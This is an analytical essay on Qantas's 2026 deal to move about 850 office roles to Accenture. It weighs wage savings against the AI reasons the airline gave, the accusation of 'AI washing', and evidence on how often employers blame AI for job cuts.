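AI could probably have handled the laundry invoice in November 2026 if it had access to the order, the delivery record and the airport manager's emails. That access would be hard to get at Qantas. Hudson's complaint about the old applications is strongest here, because even a capable model can't check a delivery record it can't open. Some access is possible, since the punctuality tool Hudson described in May already draws on several kinds of company data. But that tool makes forecasts for people to act on, while a payment system has to get each bill right.

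Automation has disappointed the outsourcing industry before. At a New York event recorded in HFS Research's *Events NY Spring Summit 2026 Day 1 Transcript* (2026), one speaker recalled a first project in 2013 with robotic process automation, software that copies a clerk's clicks and keystrokes. The speaker said its promise had "still not delivered" and not every client had fully deployed it. AI was now producing "hyper frenzied headlines", the speaker said, but companies had not organised themselves to use it. This history is a better guide to how slowly large companies change than to what AI can do, since the older software tends to fail when a form changes and a 2026 model can usually cope. A company that still hasn't fully deployed one kind of automation after 13 years may not finish deploying the next by mid-2027.

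The first handover is due by mid-2027. If AI progresses faster, models may by then be able to do much of the work that Ravi has just finished learning. The deal would look stranger, because Qantas would have moved the work to new people shortly before it stopped needing people to do it. But faster progress also makes outsourcing more sensible, because an airline that expects to need fewer clerks every year may prefer not to employ them itself. Buying less of a service is easier than repeatedly making staff redundant, and the contractor then has to deal with the people it no longer needs.

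That would be a reason for outsourcing that really depended on AI, and it would make sense even though people would do the work at first. Hudson has not offered it, perhaps because it is hard to say kindly. The reasoning would hold only if the contract lets Qantas pay less as the work shrinks, and outsourcing contracts often guarantee the contractor a minimum payment.

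## How much of the decision can cost explain?

The gap between Australian and Indian wages can explain why Qantas would send office work to India, but not why it decided to do so in 2026, because the gap has existed for decades. AI had changed by then, as Hudson told her staff, but so had Qantas's finances.

### Profit and the fuel bill

On 27 August, Qantas (2026) reported an underlying profit before tax of A$2.06 billion for the year to June 2026, down A$330 million, or 13.8%. This figure leaves out items that the company considers unusual, such as the cost of closing its Singapore airline, Jetstar Asia. Statutory profit after tax was A$1.29 billion, down A$316 million, or 19.7%. Revenue rose by 7.1%, so the fall in profit came from higher costs.

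Much of the cost pressure came from fuel. Airlines often hedge, which means fixing or capping the price of fuel in advance. Qantas (2026) told investors in April that it had hedged about 90% of its crude oil for the half-year but was largely exposed to the margin refiners charge for turning crude into jet fuel. The conflict in the Middle East had pushed that margin from US$20 a barrel in February to a peak of around US$120.

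According to a slide in Qantas's investor presentation (2026), higher fuel prices had a net impact of A$420 million. They would have added A$1.01 billion to the fuel bill, but hedging saved A$400 million, and extra revenue and reduced activity recovered another A$190 million.

The conflict therefore accounts for the whole fall in underlying profit. Without it, Qantas would have made about A$2.48 billion before tax, slightly more than in any of the five years shown in its annual report (2026). The outlook did not suggest that Qantas was in danger either. The research firm Morningstar cut its profit forecast for the following year by 15% after the results, but its *ASX airline profits fall as fuels costs jump* still put pre-tax profit at A$2.2 billion, about 8% higher than in 2025–26.

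Qantas was under more pressure on cash than on profit. It is buying aircraft faster than at any time in its history, and after paying for them it had free cash flow of minus A$75 million, down from A$440 million the year before. Net debt rose by more than A$1 billion to A$6.2 billion. Qantas dropped an A$150 million share buyback that it had announced in February and never started, though it still declared a final dividend of A$300 million.

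The fuel forecast then got worse. In August Qantas expected to spend A$3.6 billion on fuel in the six months to December. It raised that to A$3.75 billion on 6 November, the day of its annual meeting, according to Australian Aviation's *Qantas eyes fare hike, reduced capacity amid fuel crisis* (2026). Qantas also said it would cut domestic capacity by 4% in the first three months of 2027, double the cut it had planned, according to Xinhua's *Australian airline Qantas to adjust fares, capacity amid elevated fuel costs* (2026). It now expected high fuel prices until at least June 2027. It announced the Accenture deal four days after the meeting.

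The dates give little support for a connection between the two announcements. Hudson ordered the review of head-office teams in December 2025, before fuel prices jumped. The first services will move by mid-2027, too late to help with the fuel bill Qantas was warning about. At most, expensive fuel probably made the board keener on a deal that managers were already preparing.

### A savings target that comes round every year

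Qantas has a more lasting reason to cut office costs. Under its "transformation" programme, it has to find enough savings and new revenue each year to offset inflation, including pay rises. The programme delivered A$393 million in 2023–24, A$423 million in 2024–25 and A$455 million in 2025–26, and the target for 2026–27 is about A$475 million. Managers can't count the same saving twice, so they have to keep finding new ones.

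In the August results, Hudson said that cost pressures were "set to continue" and that transformation would help manage them, "including through the increased use of technology and AI". The investor presentation listed AI in procurement among the future sources of improvement, and procurement is one of the four functions that will move to Accenture first. Hudson's statement and the presentation both support her claim that AI was part of the plan. They also show that Qantas saw AI partly as a way to control costs, so evidence that it wanted to save money does not count against its interest in AI.

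Hudson was open about the cost motive in November. In an email quoted by The New Daily, she told staff that the changes were about "modernising the technology behind our business and becoming more efficient" so that Qantas could keep investing. "More efficient" could describe either using software to do a clerk's work or employing a clerk on lower pay.

### What moving 850 roles might save

Qantas has not published the cost of the 850 roles or the value of the contract, so any estimate of the saving, including the illustrative one below, depends on assumptions.

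Suppose each role costs A$130,000 a year in Australia, including pension contributions and a desk, and A$50,000 through Accenture. Both figures are higher than those for Helen and Ravi, the invented clerks, because the 850 roles are bound to include some managers and specialists. Moving one role would save A$80,000 a year, and moving all 850 would save A$68 million.

Suppose Qantas kept the work in Sydney and used AI to cut 30% of the roles. Cutting those 255 roles, at A$130,000 each, would save about A$33 million, roughly half as much as the move. To match the move's saving, automation would have to remove 523 roles, about 62% of the total.

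If Qantas moves the work first and automates 30% of it later, each automated role saves only A$50,000, so automation adds less than A$13 million to the savings.

The assumed saving per job can be checked against a figure Qantas once disclosed. When it outsourced its ground handling in 2020, it expected to save A$100 million a year on up to 2,500 jobs, according to Arab News' *Qantas cutting up to 2,500 jobs as it outsources ground handling* (2020). That is A$40,000 a job if all 2,500 went, and the low case below uses the same saving. The high case assumes more senior staff in Sydney and a cheaper service from India.

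| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly cost of a role in Australia | A$110,000 | A$130,000 | A$160,000 |
| Yearly cost of a role through Accenture | A$70,000 | A$50,000 | A$40,000 |
| Saving from moving all 850 roles | A$34 million | A$68 million | A$102 million |
| Saving from automating 30% in Australia instead | A$28 million | A$33 million | A$41 million |
| Extra saving from automating 30% after the move | A$18 million | A$13 million | A$10 million |
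| Share of roles automation in Australia must remove to match the move | 36% | 62% | 75% |

The low case is probably too low. Baggage handlers have to work at the airport, so the 2020 saving came from cheaper contractors in Australia, and Indian wages should produce a wider gap. Prices have also risen since 2020. The low case is still useful because it shows where the argument is weakest. With a gap of only A$40,000, automating 30% of the roles in Sydney would save nearly as much as moving all of them.

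In the middle case, moving the work and then automating 30% of it saves about A$81 million in total. The move accounts for 84% of that and AI for 16%. If Qantas automated first and then moved the remaining 595 roles, the total would be the same, but AI would account for 41%. AI's share of the saving therefore depends on the order of the two steps, even when every number is known. Qantas has chosen to move the work first, which gives AI the smaller share.

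A saving of A$68 million is modest for Qantas. It equals about 3% of the year's underlying profit and less than half of what Qantas added to its six-month fuel forecast on 6 November. But it would meet about a seventh of a year's transformation target, which is a lot for one contract.

### What the sum leaves out

Redundancy pay is the most obvious omission. If 600 of the 850 people each received a payout equal to half a year's employment cost, Qantas would pay A$39 million. Ordinary departures would reduce the bill a little, because 5% of the group's staff leave in a normal year, which would be about 40 of the 850.

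Qantas will also have to pay for the handover. If the Indian team worked alongside the Australian one for three months, the overlap would cost about A$11 million. With the redundancies, the total would be A$50 million, which the saving would cover in around nine months in the middle case and almost a year and a half in the low case. After the handover, Qantas would still need some people in Sydney to supervise the contractor, and their pay would reduce the saving every year.

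The table excludes the cost of running AI. At A$50,000 a year for each role replaced, this cost would reduce the saving from automating in Sydney to about A$20 million and eliminate the saving from automating after the move.

The quality of the work could matter more than any of these, because a procurement team costs far less than the goods and services it buys. If a less experienced team paid 1% too much on A$5 billion of purchases, Qantas would lose A$50 million a year, most of what it saved on salaries. But Accenture buys for many clients and may know better than Qantas what a fair price is, and paying 1% less would save Qantas another A$50 million a year.

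The calculation also makes no allowance for things going badly wrong, as they did after Qantas's 2020 ground-handling decision. Courts found that decision unlawful, and it cost Qantas A$120 million in compensation and a A$90 million fine, according to Novaknown. Together, these exceed two years of the expected saving. The office jobs are a different case, but the forecast saving from cutting them is also only an estimate.

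### The share price on 10 November

Investors seemed to like the deal. Qantas shares rose 6.34% to A$9.90 on the day of the announcement, and The Bull's *Qantas Shares Bounce 21% In Four Weeks, As Relief Rally Gathers Pace* (2026) attributed the rise to both the Accenture news and a fall in oil prices. Brent crude had dropped to US$91 a barrel.

Cheaper oil alone could have produced a rise of that size. A week earlier, on a day with no news about jobs, Qantas shares had gained 6.36% as oil fell (International Business Times, *Qantas Shares Climb 6% to Two-Month High as Oil Prices Tumble*, 2026). Its rival Virgin Australia gained nearly 9% (International Business Times, *Virgin Australia Shares Soar Nearly 9% as Oil Plunge Promises Relief*, 2026). Qantas shares also had earlier losses to recover. They had closed at A$8.65 on 27 October, down 19% in three months (The Bull, *Qantas Airways Shares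 Close Higher*, 2026).

The wider Australian market also rose on 10 November. The main index, the S&P/ASX 200, gained 1.1% to reach its highest close in two and a half months, after President Trump signalled that military action against Iran might not be necessary (RYT9's *ภาวะตลาดหุ้นออสเตรเลีย*, a Thai market report).

By a rough calculation, the deal could explain at most about 60% of the rise. Qantas has about 1.5 billion shares, so the day's gain added nearly A$900 million to its value. A saving of A$68 million a year is worth about A$48 million after tax. The shares were trading at around 12 times the past year's earnings, and at that multiple a permanent saving of A$48 million would be worth about A$550 million.

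The saving could explain the rise in the share price only under generous assumptions. Investors would have to believe that it would last forever and be hearing about it for the first time, although newspapers had reported the plan in August. In 2020, when Qantas promised a larger saving from outsourcing its ground staff, its shares were up only 1.7% that afternoon in a market that had gained 0.2%. The deal probably helped the price in November, but oil was probably the main reason for the rise.

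### Why a motive is not a cause

A saving of tens of millions a year gave Qantas a good reason to sign with Accenture, but it doesn't prove that cost was the motive, because Qantas would save the money either way. Even if Hudson's explanation is completely accurate and Qantas went to Accenture for its AI skills, Indian wages would still cut the cost of the back office by the same amount.

Cost explains the choice of India very well but the technology half of the deal rather badly. If accounts clerks had cost as much in Bengaluru as in Sydney, Qantas would almost certainly have left the work where it was, since it has given no other convincing reason to move it. It might still have hired Accenture to rebuild its data platforms.

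It is harder to say what Qantas would have done without AI. Companies were sending back-office work to India long before chatbots existed, so they can make a deal like this without AI. But Qantas could have made the same saving in 2016 or 2021, and instead it kept these jobs in Australia. One possible reason for the change is that Accenture's upfront investment is worth more to Qantas now that its cash is going into new aircraft. Another is the pace of AI, which Hudson cites. We can't tell from the size of the saving which reason is right.

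A belief in fast AI progress would lower the expected savings from moving the jobs. If AI could replace 80% of these roles by 2029, only 170 would remain, and having them in India instead of Sydney would save less than A$14 million a year. Most of the benefit of moving would come in the two years or so before that, but two years of savings at A$68 million a year would comfortably exceed the one-off costs of about A$50 million. This is a possible answer to Uri Gal's objection about the order, because on these numbers Qantas could expect AI to replace most of the jobs and still profit from moving them first.

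## Is the accusation of AI washing fair?

The accusation is a fair criticism of how Qantas explained the cuts, though some of the accusers claimed more than anyone outside the company can know. Qantas did not say that AI had already replaced the 850 people, and it disclosed the move to India in the same announcement. But it cited the speed of AI as a reason for giving their work to lower-paid people in another country, without explaining the connection.

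### Who accused Qantas, and of what

The ASU made the most direct charge, accusing Qantas of "using AI to launder their cuts to Australian jobs" (Jose and Chen, Reuters, 12 November). Scott Cowen, the union's assistant national secretary, spoke of a "race to the bottom" and said corporate Australia was copying a "failed tactic".

His colleague Angus McFarland told The New Daily that the decision should be "chilling" to all Australians, "because no Australian benefits from this". That is too strong, since Qantas has many Australian shareholders, who benefit from lower costs. McFarland's quoted remarks are about jobs and skills leaving the country and don't mention AI. The line about AI being an excuse is the newspaper's summary of the union's case.

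Melissa Donnelly, secretary of the Australian Council of Trade Unions (ACTU), the national union federation, was more careful. She told Reuters that unions saw a danger of employers using AI "simply as a cover" for job cuts in Australia. She mentioned Qantas, along with the big banks, only when she asked for transparency and genuine consultation.

The position of Barbara Pocock, a Greens senator and the party's employment spokesperson, is less clear. Reuters reported her concern that big companies were engaging in "AI washing". The Communist Party of Australia's *Greens slam Qantas job cuts* (2026) contains a longer text of her statement, which doesn't use the term. In it she complains twice of "AI-driven job cuts" and accuses corporations of "hiding behind claims of cost savings". That is close to the opposite accusation, since AI washing means using AI as an excuse for cuts made to save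 money. Her more consistent objection seems to be that profitable companies shouldn't cut jobs for either reason.

Fewer people used the phrase "AI washing" than the headlines suggest. The union said "launder" and Donnelly said "cover". EconoTimes' *Qantas Says Accenture Deal Is Expected to Affect About 850 Roles* (2026) applied the label to Donnelly's remark, and added that it was only an allegation. Uri Gal, a professor at the University of Sydney Business School, was the only critic Reuters quoted using the term in a full sentence.

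Qantas's spokesperson told Reuters that the airline would keep consulting unions and was focused on "redeployment opportunities" and support for staff, but did not respond to the concerns about AI washing. The lack of a response proves little, because a company about to negotiate with a union has good reason not to debate its motives in the press. Without one, the best statement of Qantas's case is the email Hudson had already sent to staff.

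### From exaggerated products to exaggerated causes

The term "AI washing" is modelled on "greenwashing", which means exaggerating how environmentally friendly a company is. AI washing first meant exaggerating how much AI a product or business uses, usually to impress customers or investors. In 2024, for example, the US Securities and Exchange Commission penalised two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, for false claims about their use of AI.

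The term is still used in that sense. The Digital Speaker's *Qantas's AI Readiness*, an assessment on a professional speaker's website, uses it that way when warning that a regulator can ask Qantas to prove its public claims about AI. Hudson's claim that an AI tool had improved punctuality by three to four points would be AI washing in this sense if the tool were an ordinary spreadsheet, but nobody has suggested that it is.

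By 2026 people were also using the term for layoffs. According to the University of Sydney's *Meta and Microsoft have joined the tech layoff tsunami* (2026), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, applied it to companies that blame AI for layoffs they would have made anyway. Altman sells AI, so he has an interest in it not being blamed for unemployment, but his description is useful.

Critics disagree about what the companies are covering up. The University of Sydney article describes the view that technology firms hired too many people during the pandemic and now find AI a "more palatable explanation" than their own mistake. That doesn't fit Qantas, which was cutting ground staff in 2020. HCAMag's *'AI washing' masking real reason for layoffs, expert warns* reports that Toby Walsh, chief scientist at the UNSW Sydney AI Institute, blamed poor management. This fits Qantas a little better. The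 airline has accumulated more than 1,000 poorly connected applications, so it has presumably put off some maintenance, and citing "the pace of AI" as the reason to fix them is more flattering than citing decades of delay.

Whether the accusation against Qantas is fair depends partly on how AI washing is defined. Reuters defined it as attributing layoffs to AI when the "primary driver" may be something else, such as moving jobs offshore. Altman's test is whether the company would have made the cuts anyway. Suppose an airline moves a job from Sydney to India to save A$80,000 a year, but would have kept it in Sydney had progress in AI not prompted it to reorganise the whole department. Blaming AI is AI washing by the Reuters definition, because the saving is the main reason for the move, but not by Altman's, because the job would have stayed without AI. Qantas may well be in this position.

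### Three different charges

People who accuse Qantas of AI washing could mean that AI played no part in the cuts, that it played a small part which Qantas exaggerated, or that Qantas is citing future automation it expects as an excuse for offshoring jobs now. Different evidence would settle each claim, and most of it is in documents that only Qantas and Accenture have.

| Charge | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
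|---|---|---|
| AI played no part | A business case that Qantas approved on wage savings alone, before anyone brought up AI | Board papers showing that the deal failed without AI, or jobs that software takes over at the handover |
| Qantas exaggerated AI's part | An internal estimate that most of the savings come from lower pay | An estimate that most come from software, or a plan to move few jobs until the software is ready |
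| Later automation is an excuse for offshoring now | A contract with no dates or targets for automation, and about as many clerks in 2030 as in 2027 | Contractual deadlines, automatic price cuts and a steadily shrinking team in India |

#### Did AI play no part?

The charge that Qantas passed off offshoring as replacement by AI is the easiest to make and probably the least accurate. Reuters reported that unions had argued that lower-paid offshore employees, not AI, were replacing Australian workers. That is largely right for the first stage of the Qantas deal, since according to Qantas's own statement, Accenture's staff will do the work before AI transforms it. But Hudson never claimed that software had taken over the 850 jobs.

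Some of the confusion came from the press. The New Daily wrote that Hudson had "blamed" the pace of AI for the "sudden axing" of the jobs, and Reuters called the deal part of an "AI-driven overhaul". Hudson said that "the scale and speed of change in this space is unprecedented", and Information Age's version of the quote continued, "unlike anything businesses have seen in generations". She was explaining why the company was reorganising, but readers of the headlines could easily take her words as a claim about who or what would do the work.

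AI seems to have had some influence on the decision to reorganise. In August, before there was a deal to defend, Newell described Project iQ as a plan for AI as well as for lower costs. By then, Qantas had also appointed an executive to run its AI strategy and put at least one working tool into its operations centre. A company planning to offshore hundreds of jobs might talk about AI from the start, but it probably wouldn't take those steps if AI were only an excuse.

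The missing breakdown of the 850 roles would help show whether the accusation is fair. If software takes over even 50 of them at the handover, the claim that AI played no part is false.

Even the ASU doesn't make this charge consistently. Cowen told Information Age that "the cost of technology change should not be borne by the workers", which implies that some technology change is taking place.

#### Did Qantas exaggerate AI's part?

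The critics have a stronger case on this point. In the extracts from her email that newspapers published, Hudson wrote about the speed of AI, the progress of other organisations, the old software and the shortage of specialists. She did not mention wages, and the closest she came was "becoming more efficient". In the previous section's illustrative calculation, the move accounted for 84% of the savings and later automation for 16%.

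Hudson's emphasis can reasonably be defended on the grounds that the deal is not only meant to save money. In May she told investors that AI could create value "not just for reduced costs but to deliver better revenue outcomes", in remarks reprinted by HR Leader. If Accenture's work on the data platforms lets Qantas rebook stranded passengers faster or sell more seats, the gain could exceed what it saves on clerks. AI could then be the main reason for the partnership as a whole, and Hudson's email would describe it accurately.

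However, the 850 people wanted an explanation of their own job losses, not of the partnership as a whole. Qantas could have told Helen, the invented accounts clerk, something like this: "We are hiring Accenture to rebuild our systems. We are also moving your work to India, because it costs less there. Later we expect software to do much of it." All of this is consistent with what Qantas announced. Hudson told staff about the systems, the move to India and the later software, but did not say that the work costs less in India.

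The omission matters because the ASU was asking for this information, telling Australian Aviation that its members "deserved an honest explanation" of what had changed since August. Neither AI nor Indian wages had changed enough in 14 weeks to explain a switch from no plan to a signed contract. The most likely change is that Qantas and Accenture had finished negotiating.

This is a mild case compared with other things that people call AI washing. Qantas said openly what would happen but was evasive about why, whereas a company that dismisses 850 people, announces that AI now does their work and quietly hires 850 others abroad has lied about what happened. By the definition mostly used in this dispute, the accusation still fits the office jobs but not the technology half of the deal.

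#### Is later automation an excuse for offshoring now?

In July, four months before the announcement, an opinion piece in The New Daily (2026) objected to how large Australian companies talk about AI: "A speculative future is being used to rationalise present-day decisions." The writer defined AI washing as using stories about AI to legitimise "more conventional forms of corporate retrenchment", and thought the stories did this by making familiar decisions look inevitable.

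Qantas invited this charge by announcing that the work would go to Accenture's teams and that AI would transform it "in time", which shows that the offshoring comes first. Hudson also made the change sound inevitable when she wrote that "standing still is not an option for us", but keeping the accounts team in Mascot and giving it better software would have been a change too.

The word "speculative" is the weak part of the objection. AI could already do many clerical tasks in November 2026, and a company that planned its 2030 staffing on the assumption that AI would not improve would be badly run. The main uncertainty is whether and when Accenture will get the software working in Qantas's systems. Pocock said in her statement that the cost of a Bureau of Meteorology website project, on which Accenture and Deloitte worked, had grown from A$4 million to A$96 million. This is one project, described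 by a political opponent of both the firm and the government, but it is a reason not to treat the promised automation as certain.

Nobody can settle this charge for a few years. If Accenture's Indian team is doing the same amount of work at half its original size by 2030, Qantas will have been telling the truth about its plans. The words "in time" will look empty if the team hasn't shrunk. Qantas could shorten the wait by publishing its automation targets, and its failure to give any slightly supports the critics. Qantas can't break a promise that has no date or number, so Donnelly's phrase "with no accountability" fits it well.

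### Uri Gal's argument

Gal's case has two parts, one about incentives and one about the order of events.

The first part, he told Reuters, is that a company that cuts jobs to reduce costs "may face criticism", while one that presents the same decision as an AI transformation "can appear innovative and forward-looking". More and more companies are blaming AI for job cuts, and they would have reason to do so whether or not AI was the cause. People should therefore be cautious about accepting AI as the main explanation.

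Gal's point is sound, but the incentive is weaker than it looks. Investors may admire an AI transformation, but employees and senators mostly don't. When the ASU claimed in February that AI was replacing 30 head-office staff, Qantas denied it, as Croft reported, so the airline did not then think AI was the more comfortable explanation. Pocock attacked the November cuts as both "AI-driven" and greedy in the same statement. Gal's point better explains why Hudson might talk about AI to the share market than why she would put it in an email to people about to lose their jobs.

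The second part is stronger. Gal said the decision appeared to be conventional outsourcing and showed how AI can help justify a restructure before the technology has produced any gains. He pointed out that Qantas "explicitly states" that AI and automation will come after the transfer, and asked why other employees need to take over the work first if AI is what makes the jobs redundant.

Gal (2026) does not think AI is mostly hype. In *Tech companies are blaming massive layoffs on AI*, he wrote in March that firms needed fewer junior employees for routine analytical and administrative work, which describes a good part of what Qantas is sending to India. He questioned whether companies were confusing real technological change with "decisions that would have been made regardless". So he can accept that AI will eventually do Helen's job and still ask why Ravi, the invented clerk in Bengaluru,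 has to do it until then.

Qantas said that AI was changing business quickly. It never asserted the question's premise, that AI had made these particular jobs redundant. Hudson therefore did not contradict herself, but she still has to explain how fast progress in AI leads to employing more people in Bengaluru.

Telstra, another Accenture client, has also combined AI with a move to India. It cut jobs from its AI joint venture with the firm and sent some of the work there, Jose and Chen reported. This makes Qantas's plan look only slightly less odd, because Accenture has large teams in India and will tend to recommend plans that use them. Jose and Chen also described other Australian companies that had cut staff at home while expanding in India, the Philippines and Vietnam, without explicitly mentioning AI. Those cases support Gal's reading of the Qantas deal as conventional outsourcing, because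 they suggest that companies would be sending this kind of work abroad even without AI.

### Three answers to Gal's question

#### The work has to be standardised first

Before software can take over, people have to agree on one set of rules, clean up the records in Qantas's old systems, and keep paying suppliers in the meantime. On this view, Ravi's job is a temporary but necessary stage between Helen's job and the software.

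A contractor may also be better than the airline at getting departments to use the same procedure. Managers in two departments can spend years defending their own ways of approving a bill. Once Qantas signs a contract that lists a single procedure, it is much harder for those managers to insist on their own.

This explains why AI can't take over at once, but it hardly explains why the people doing the work in the meantime should be in India. Accenture could standardise the process with Helen still in Sydney, though that would cost more. Qantas has said that some of Accenture's work will stay in Australia, so the arrangement is evidently possible.

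#### Rivals are already using AI

The answer closest to what Hudson said is that Qantas may be falling behind. She told staff that "leading organisations around the world are well progressed" in using AI to transform how they work. If competitors are pulling ahead, Qantas can't wait for perfect software, and signing with Accenture now may be the fastest way to catch up.

That is plausible for the data platforms, because an airline that predicts delays better than its rivals will win some of their passengers. It is hard to believe for the back office. The previous section's middle estimate of the saving from moving all 850 roles was A$68 million a year. Qantas's revenue was A$25.5 billion, so the saving is worth about 80 cents on a A$300 fare. Passengers won't switch to Virgin Australia over 80 cents, so a rival with better back-office AI could not do Qantas much harm.

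An AI race would also be a strange reason to put the automation second. If Qantas were worried about falling behind on AI in procurement, it would want to introduce it as soon as possible, and teaching the work to a new team in another country takes months that it could use to work on the software. Competition over costs would explain the move to India much better, but then the pressure would come from rivals with lower costs, however they achieve them, and AI would no longer be the explanation.

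#### Nobody wants permanent staff for work that is about to disappear

The best answer to Gal is that Qantas might be moving the work to other people *because* it expects AI to make the jobs redundant, since a service is easier to shrink than a permanent workforce. Accenture also has other clients, so it may be able to use Ravi elsewhere when Qantas needs less of his time, while Helen's employer has only one accounts department. This advantage will fade if AI takes over the same work for every client at once.

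The argument works well for vacancies. If one of Helen's colleagues resigns in 2027, the airline has good reason not to hire a permanent replacement. The argument is much weaker for Helen herself, because the airline has to make her redundant to move her job.

With the earlier invented figures, Helen costs the airline A$100,000 a year, Ravi costs A$30,000, Helen's redundancy payout is A$50,000, and software will take over the job in two years. If the airline keeps Helen until then, it spends A$200,000 on her pay and A$50,000 on the payout. If it moves the job to Ravi now, it spends A$60,000 on Ravi and the same A$50,000 on the payout. The A$140,000 saving comes entirely from the difference in pay, so the airline would save nothing by moving the job early if Ravi cost as much as Helen.

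Uncertainty about AI also favours waiting. Helen might resign or retire before the software arrives, and then the airline would owe her no redundancy pay. If 5% of the 850 left each year, the rate across the group, about 190 would be gone within five years without any dismissals. And if the software never worked properly, an airline that had waited would still have an experienced accounts team.

Some managers would reply that waiting is worse for everyone, because a team that shrinks a little every year does poor work and its members never know who is next. They have a point, since one clear announcement, with retraining and a decent payout, could be kinder than five years of rumours. The rumours at Mascot had already lasted most of a year. But this is a reason to tell people early, and Qantas could have done that without sending their work to Bengaluru in 2027.

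Expected automation can therefore justify a hiring freeze, and it makes a flexible contract more attractive. It can justify removing current employees years before the software is ready only when combined with the wage gap. This is still the most respectable reason anyone could give for the order Qantas chose, but Hudson hasn't given it. A sensible company could have acted as Qantas did for reasons involving AI, but that doesn't establish whether Qantas did.

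## How often do employers blame AI for cuts that have other causes?

Some employers blame AI for job cuts that have other causes, but nobody knows how often. The best-known figures record the reasons companies give for cutting jobs, which outsiders can rarely check. Employment data up to mid-2026 show no mass replacement of workers by AI, but employers have attributed so few cuts to AI that the data would look much the same whether all or none of those claims were true.

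Official bodies have noticed the practice but have not measured it, and the evidence does not allow a precise estimate of how common it is. The French Treasury's *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effects on Employment* (2026) places the first redundancies attributable to AI mainly in finance and IT, but adds that AI is "sometimes used as a cover for other reasons for redundancies".

### The American count

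The most widely quoted figures come from Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a Chicago firm that helps dismissed workers find new jobs. Each month it counts the job cuts US employers announce and sorts them by the reason employers give. Employers announced 75,321 cuts in November 2026, up 71% from October, according to Blumenfeld (2026) in *Challenger Report*. They cited AI for 20,992 of them, according to Human Resources Director's *AI job cuts near 21,000, the highest monthly total since May* (2026). That brought cuts attributed to AI to 142,393 for the year so far and 214,218 since 2023.

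Employers attributed about 21% of announced job cuts to AI in the first 11 months of 2026, up from under 5% in the same months of 2025. The number of cuts attributed to AI grew by 160%, but the share also rose because employers announced 41% fewer cuts overall.

The figures vary a lot from month to month. The table uses the two sources above, Challenger, Gray & Christmas' *Challenger Report* (2025) and, for March, Trading Economics' *November US Job Cuts Remain Elevated*.

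| Month | Cuts attributed to AI | Share of all announced cuts |
|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | 6,280 | 9% |
| March 2026 | 15,341 | 25% |
| October 2026 | 1,265 | 3% |
| November 2026 | 20,992 | 28% |

The 16-fold rise in job cuts attributed to AI between October and November probably came from a few large companies' announcements, not from a matching improvement in AI's ability to replace workers. Procter & Gamble, a household-goods company based in Cincinnati, Ohio, said in November that it would shrink its product-supply workforce by 20% to 30% by 2030, and it named AI among the reasons. In the same month, consumer-products companies announced 16,807 cuts, up from 2,304 a year earlier, and cuts in Ohio rose from 1,380 to 15,790, the most of any state. Procter & Gamble probably accounts for most of both increases. If Challenger counted the company's plan under AI, that four-year target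 also explains most of the national increase in cuts attributed to AI.

The firm thinks the use of AI is spreading. Its chief revenue officer, Andy Challenger, said that consumer-goods makers and insurers, "not just technology companies", were now citing AI. He is right about what the companies said. Insurers announced 5,711 cuts in November, a record for the industry, and one of them, Allstate, cited AI as a factor. But Procter & Gamble's product supply jobs are in factories and warehouses as well as offices, so some of its workers may be replaced by conveyor belts and robots of a kind that existed long before chatbots.

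### Why stated reasons can't show causes

Challenger counts only American job cuts. If it had to classify the 850 at Qantas, its staff could reasonably list them under AI, because Hudson cited the pace of AI, or just as reasonably under restructuring. Neither label would show that people in India were going to do most of the work. A decision with several causes gets a single label, and the company's press office has a large say in which one.

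Even an honest company may not know whether AI caused a job cut, because managers can't observe whether they would have kept the job without it. Suppose an airline's finance director has to cut the accounts budget by 10%, and the airline has just bought invoice software. She dismisses an accounts clerk and says the software made it possible. That may be true, but she would have had to dismiss somebody anyway, and without the software she might have chosen someone in payroll instead.

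The count can also be too low. It leaves out a company that replaces clerks with software but calls the change "simplification". It also leaves out a company that stops hiring and lets its accounts team shrink as people leave, because that company has no cut to announce or explain.

Employers can blame AI for cuts it didn't cause and give other reasons for cuts it did, and these errors can cancel out in the total. In a hypothetical country, AI is the main cause of 100 job cuts in a year, and employers attribute 100 cuts to AI. But 40 of those were really due to offshoring, and employers described another 40 that AI did cause as restructuring. The total is correct, but four in ten of the workers who were told they lost their jobs to AI were given the wrong reason. An accurate total is therefore weak evidence about the extent of AI washing.

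A company that announces a target for 2030 may miss or abandon it. *Human Resources Director* points out that announced cuts don't always lead to job losses, and that Challenger records employers' reasons without verifying them.

### What employers say in surveys

Employers have less reason to impress anyone when they answer an official survey, because the statisticians publish only totals. In August 2026 the Australian Bureau of Statistics added questions about AI to its quarterly survey of job vacancies. The bureau's *AI has low impact on job vacancies in August* (2026) reports that about 82% of businesses said AI had not affected their vacancies, 4% said it had reduced them and less than 1% said it had increased them. In information media and telecommunications, 16% reported a reduction, the highest share of any industry.

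Employers expected AI to have a somewhat larger effect later. About 8% thought it would reduce their vacancies over the next 12 months, and two-thirds expected no effect, according to Xinhua's *Two-thirds of Australian businesses expect no AI impact on job vacancies* (2026).

The gap between the 4% and Challenger's 21% doesn't show that employers exaggerate in public. The 4% is a share of Australian businesses, so a café with three staff seems to count as much as an airline with 28,000, even though big companies are the ones that announce big cuts. The survey also asked about vacancies, not existing jobs, so an employer that had replaced half its clerks with software could truthfully answer that AI had not changed its vacancies.

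Surveys of larger companies also point to small effects now and bigger ones later. The Reserve Bank of Australia questioned more than 100 medium and large firms for *Technology Investment and AI* (2025), and they expected AI to save labour over the long term. Genre and Parpais reported on some 7,000 firms that the French central bank surveyed in early 2026. Two-thirds of those with at least 20 employees used generative AI, mainly in support functions, and firms expected a "moderately negative impact on employment" over three years.

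The French result is relevant to Qantas because Qantas is handing support functions to Accenture. The result makes Hudson's claim that other organisations are well advanced more believable, at least if using AI counts as being advanced, but it doesn't suggest that many of them had already stopped needing their clerks.

### What payroll records show

Economists can check whether employment has fallen in the jobs that AI can do, rather than rely on the reasons employers give for cuts. To do this, they need a measure of exposure, meaning how much of an occupation's work AI could take over.

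The most detailed study of this kind, *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), used records from ADP, which runs payrolls for other American firms. Its main sample followed the same firms from January 2021 to June 2026 and covered between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees each month.

They measured exposure in two ways. One used ratings by GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, of how easily a language model could automate each task in a standard American list of job tasks. Helen's matching of invoices to orders would score high, and driving to the airport to count blankets would score low. The other used records of what people ask Anthropic's model Claude to do, including whether they hand it a whole task or work on the task with it. These measures describe what AI could do and what people use it for, but they don't show whether a particular employer has installed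 any AI.

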